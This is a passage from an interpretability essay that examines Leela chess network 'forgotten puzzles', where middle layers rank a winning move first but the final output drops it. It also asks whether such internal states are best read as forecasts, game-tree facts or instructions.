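### Telling the accounts apart in Sokoban

Taufeeque and colleagues have already removed the connections that let one direction suppress another, which left both routes active. A further test could examine this altered network's channels for the next action when the agent is in position to make either push. If the arrow that is normally suppressed makes those channels favour its own push, it has a directive role that suppression usually blocks. If it helps extend its route but doesn't affect the next action, it is better read as a supposition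 or a conditional fact.

A second test would use the network's estimate of future reward, which may depend on how many squares are active in the path channels. Suppose each of the two routes is four pushes long. While both routes are represented, eight squares are active, though the box needs only four pushes. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a network that treated every active square as a future push would predict a loss of 0.8 instead of 0.4, ignoring any extra walking. Its estimate should rise by about 0.4 when one route disappears, even if the agent is standing still. If there is no such rise, the network does not treat the losing route as something that will happen.

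## Winning moves the chess network finds but does not play

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions where Leela's activations carry information about a winning line but its output favours another move. These positions, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, are a better test of the forecast, game-tree and instruction readings than puzzles Leela solves, which can't distinguish between the three.

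### Reading a move from each layer

Leela normally computes its move scores from the vectors after its last layer. The *logit lens*, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020, applies the same output step to the vectors after each earlier layer. The resulting move probabilities show roughly what the network would play if the remaining layers added nothing.

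Leela needs a modified version of the method because of how its layers work. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other squares, and then a *feed-forward* step, which works on each square separately:

$$h' = \text{norm}(\alpha h + \text{attention}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = \text{norm}(\alpha h' + \text{feedforward}(h'))$$

Here $h$ is the vector at a square, $\alpha$ is a constant of about 2.34, and "norm" rescales the result. To read a move after layer 8 (the 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14), Sandmann and colleagues set the attention and feed-forward terms to zero in every later layer. They keep the rescaling because the output step normally receives rescaled vectors.

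The logit lens can mislead because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it assumes that earlier layers store information in the format the output step expects. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it works poorly on several language models and is biased even where it is useful. That paper's "tuned lens" corrects the format by training a translation for each layer to match the final output, so it would tend to hide the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues were looking for.

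In Leela, the readings at least make sense as chess. Sandmann and colleagues held a tournament between the layers, each playing its top move. The rating rose from 609 for layer 0 to 1082 for layer 10, 1670 for layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. But the top move often changes from layer to layer, even in puzzles that Leela solves. In one such puzzle, a winning knight sacrifice ranks first at layer 8, behind a losing queen check at layers 9 and 10, and behind a rook move at layer 12, before finishing first with a probability of 87.5%. So a reading from a middle layer is what the output step would compute from an intermediate result, not a decision that the network made and later reversed.

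### Which puzzles Leela forgets

A puzzle is forgotten if the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if Leela gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the correct earlier moves have been played, so Leela misses only the first move.

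In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, where Leela finds the winning move but does not play it, the winning line involves a sacrifice. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but Leela plays a quiet move instead 68.3% of the time.

A puzzle counts if any one layer ranks the right move first, so some of the 8,648 could be correct by chance. Early layers favour captures, for example, and 78% of the right moves are captures. But many of the solutions last until late in the network. The right move ranks first after layer 13 in 43.7% of the puzzles and after the attention step of layer 14 in 63.4%, so the last attention step tends to help. In most forgotten puzzles, the feed-forward step that follows, the last step before the output, removes the right move from first place.

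### A mate in two at 5.8%

In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and checkmate on the next turn. Leela retreats the queen instead. The table shows the probability of each of three moves at selected layers.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
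| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

The retreat to c8 is a serious mistake. The conventional chess engine Stockfish evaluates the resulting position as almost five pawns worse for Black, roughly the value of a rook.

The capture is already among the top moves at layer 0, along with several other queen captures, so its early lead probably comes from a preference for winning material rather than from look-ahead. To test whether look-ahead contributes later, Sandmann and colleagues cut the link in attention head L12H12 that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to f1. This lowered the final probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, a fall of 1.79 in log odds. So the information about the coming mate still affects the output, but something else outweighs it.

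### Whether look-ahead still works in these puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the 3rd move's target square has a far larger effect than patching other squares. In 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting one specific link in L12H12 does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.

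Probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles, against 90% on solved ones. The researchers gave the probe the correct first move, since Leela doesn't choose it. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the look-ahead is weaker. The 3rd move may be harder to predict in these positions. The set of forgotten puzzles is also much smaller, which leaves less data for training a probe. A stricter test would train the probe on solved puzzles and try it on forgotten ones, to check whether the network stores the information in the same form in both.

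These tests show that look-ahead is present in most forgotten puzzles, but not that it always put the right move on top. To measure how often it did, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching clearly revealed look-ahead and the right move was still on top at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are minimums, because information can reach the first move's square by other routes. Even so, the claim that Leela found the right move by looking ahead and then lost it is secure for some of the 8,648 puzzles and only plausible for the others.

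### Cautious chess

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the network's failure to play winning moves it has found to what they call *safety priors*. "Safety" here means cautious chess, such as protecting one's own king and dealing with the opponent's threats, not AI safety.

To measure caution, they borrowed scoring rules from an old version of Stockfish whose programmers wrote separate formulas for king safety, threats and other features. For a feature $c$, they calculated how much the moves that layer $\ell$ favours would change it on average:

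$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at that layer, $s$ is the current position, and $s_m$ is the position after $m$. In 10,000 ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that make the player's king safer and reduce the opponent's threats.

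To counter this caution, they then calculated which change in the activations would make the final output less sensitive to the opponent's threats, averaged it over ordinary positions, and added the resulting vector to all 64 squares after layer 13. With the vector added, Leela played the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They used none of these puzzles to choose the vector or its strength.

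The steering vector is the same for every puzzle and every square, so it carries no information about which move wins, and that information must already be in the network. But steering does more than recover winning moves that the network ranked first at one layer and later dropped. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved 34.4% of those in which the right move had not ranked first at any layer, and it made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had solved before. Chess puzzles favor aggressive moves, so making a network more aggressive will solve some of them regardless of why it failed before.

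Two further results support the idea of a late override. Random vectors helped much less, and when the researchers steered at layer 2 instead, about three-quarters of the gain for the right move still appeared only in the final layer. They ran these causal experiments on only one network, though. Several other Leela networks also forget puzzles, but nobody has shown that caution is the reason there, and Sandmann and colleagues don't describe how the network implements it.

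Language models show something similar. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) found that when a prompt contains wrong examples, answers read from earlier layers can be more accurate than the final ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that a model can hold a readable answer in its middle layers and still not select it.

### Scoring the missed mate

Sandmann and colleagues don't discuss whether the network's states are forecasts, facts or instructions, so the verdicts in this table come from applying those readings to their example. In that example, the state carries information about the mating move, and Leela has just retreated its queen.

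| Reading | Content | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of own play | Black will take on f1 and then give mate | False |
| Game-tree fact | Taking on f1 leads to mate on the next turn | True |
| Instruction | Take on f1 | Unfulfilled |
| Two-way state | Taking on f1 leads to mate, so take on f1 | True as a description, unfulfilled as an instruction |
| No content | None | Nothing to score |

Someone who favours the forecast interpretation can make the forecast conditional: if Black takes on f1 and White replies as expected, Leela will give mate. Such a forecast is true in every forgotten puzzle, because the filter required Leela to find the later moves. Forgotten puzzles are therefore evidence only against the unconditional forecast. Distinguishing the conditional forecast from the game-tree fact would require puzzles in which Leela finds the first move but misses the follow-up.

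A defender of the plain forecast reading could accept that the forecast is often wrong. Forgotten puzzles make up 27% of the two sets combined, and Millikan's theory allows that rate of failure. But the defender would have to explain those failures in terms of what the state is for, and Leela's training never compared such states with the network's later moves.

On the game-tree reading, Leela's low estimate of Black's chances needs an explanation. Black has a mate available in this position, but Leela gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning and a 96.0% chance of losing. Once the queen has taken on f1, the estimated chance of winning jumps to 99.8%. On average, Leela gives the player a 21.6% chance of winning in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. If the network has registered that mate is available, one would expect the average for forgotten puzzles to be higher.

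Sandmann and colleagues' explanation is that the win estimate takes account of the moves Leela is likely to play. They compared it with an average over the positions one move later:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,V(s_m)$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is Leela's final probability for each move and $V(s_m)$ is its estimate after that move. For forgotten puzzles the formula gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The win estimate thus behaves like a forecast for a player who will probably miss the winning move. The last feed-forward step may spoil both the move probabilities and the win estimate, since both come from the vectors it produces. This explanation is simpler than the one available to a defender of the game-tree reading, who can say that Leela contains both kinds of description and stores the fact about the mate separately from a forecast of the result.

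Under the **instruction** reading, it is not unusual for an instruction to go unfulfilled. The state still makes the capture more likely, since cutting the link lowers the capture's probability, but not by enough for the network to play it. The low win estimate also needs no explanation under this reading, because an instruction to take on f1 does not describe who is winning.

Forgotten puzzles fit the **two-way** reading, but they don't show that a single state both describes the future and gives an instruction. On that reading, the state is like a hen's food call that a chick ignores, in that the description is true but the instruction isn't followed. Two separate states would produce the same result. The state at the mating move's target square could be purely descriptive, and the state at f1, which receives information from it through L12H12, could be purely directive.

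Someone who thinks the states have no content can describe all this as one signal outweighing another. They can also explain why it is natural to call the capture "right" by saying that training would have rewarded it. The claim about training needed checking, because Leela's training doesn't directly reward solving puzzles.

### Whether the state or the later layers went wrong

Training taught Leela's policy network to match how often a tree search visits each move. If the search visited quiet moves more often in these positions, the network would be matching it as trained, and "forgetting" would be the wrong word. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

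This bears on direction of fit. Steering changed the network's move to match the winning line, but the researchers chose that correction because they wanted solved puzzles. The search gives a standard that doesn't depend on their wishes. Had these positions come up in training, the error would have pushed the network towards playing the capture, not towards dropping its representation of the mate. A plain forecast of the retreating player's moves would have to be corrected to match the retreat. A true description of the game tree would need no correction, while an unfulfilled instruction would call for a change in what the network does.

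The check also matters to a theory like Millikan's, on which the state's truth condition depends on whether the later layers' purpose is to match the search, find the best move or win games. In nearly all forgotten puzzles, the state is true whichever purpose they have, because the search favours the winning line, the line does win, and Leela would play the rest of it correctly. The purpose makes a difference in 49 puzzles, where the search misses a win that Stockfish confirms. In these puzzles, a state about the winning line would be true if the purpose is to find the best move and false if it is to match the search.

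So if the state has descriptive content of this kind, the fault lies in the layers that use it, though those layers aren't defective in general. The final output is closer than layer 13 to the search's preferences in 92.7% of solved puzzles, while layer 13 is closer in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. Discounting sacrifices probably helps Leela in ordinary games, where most ways of giving up a queen are blunders. Similarly, a bee that ignores dances pointing to a lake will usually be right, but it will ignore an accurate dance if the lake has dried up and flowers have grown there.

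One reason for caution about this verdict is that, on Millikan's account, functions come from what actually happened, and Sandmann and colleagues think these positions most likely never occurred in training. The search shows only what training *would* have rewarded. The argument also depends on states of the same type having led to good moves during training. The solved puzzles make that likely, because in them the same attention head carries the same kind of information and Leela plays the winning move, but they are not a record of training.

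The second is that the state may be less complete than the label "mate" suggests. The probes test whether the network encodes where the 3rd move goes, and a network could encode that without encoding that the move wins. If so, the later layers received an accurate but incomplete description, and the state is partly responsible for the failure after all. Reading the win estimate at each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did for the moves, would help to decide this. If the estimate is high at layer 12 and drops sharply in the final feed-forward step, the network had encoded the win and then discarded it. If the estimate is low throughout, the network found the mating move without encoding that it wins.
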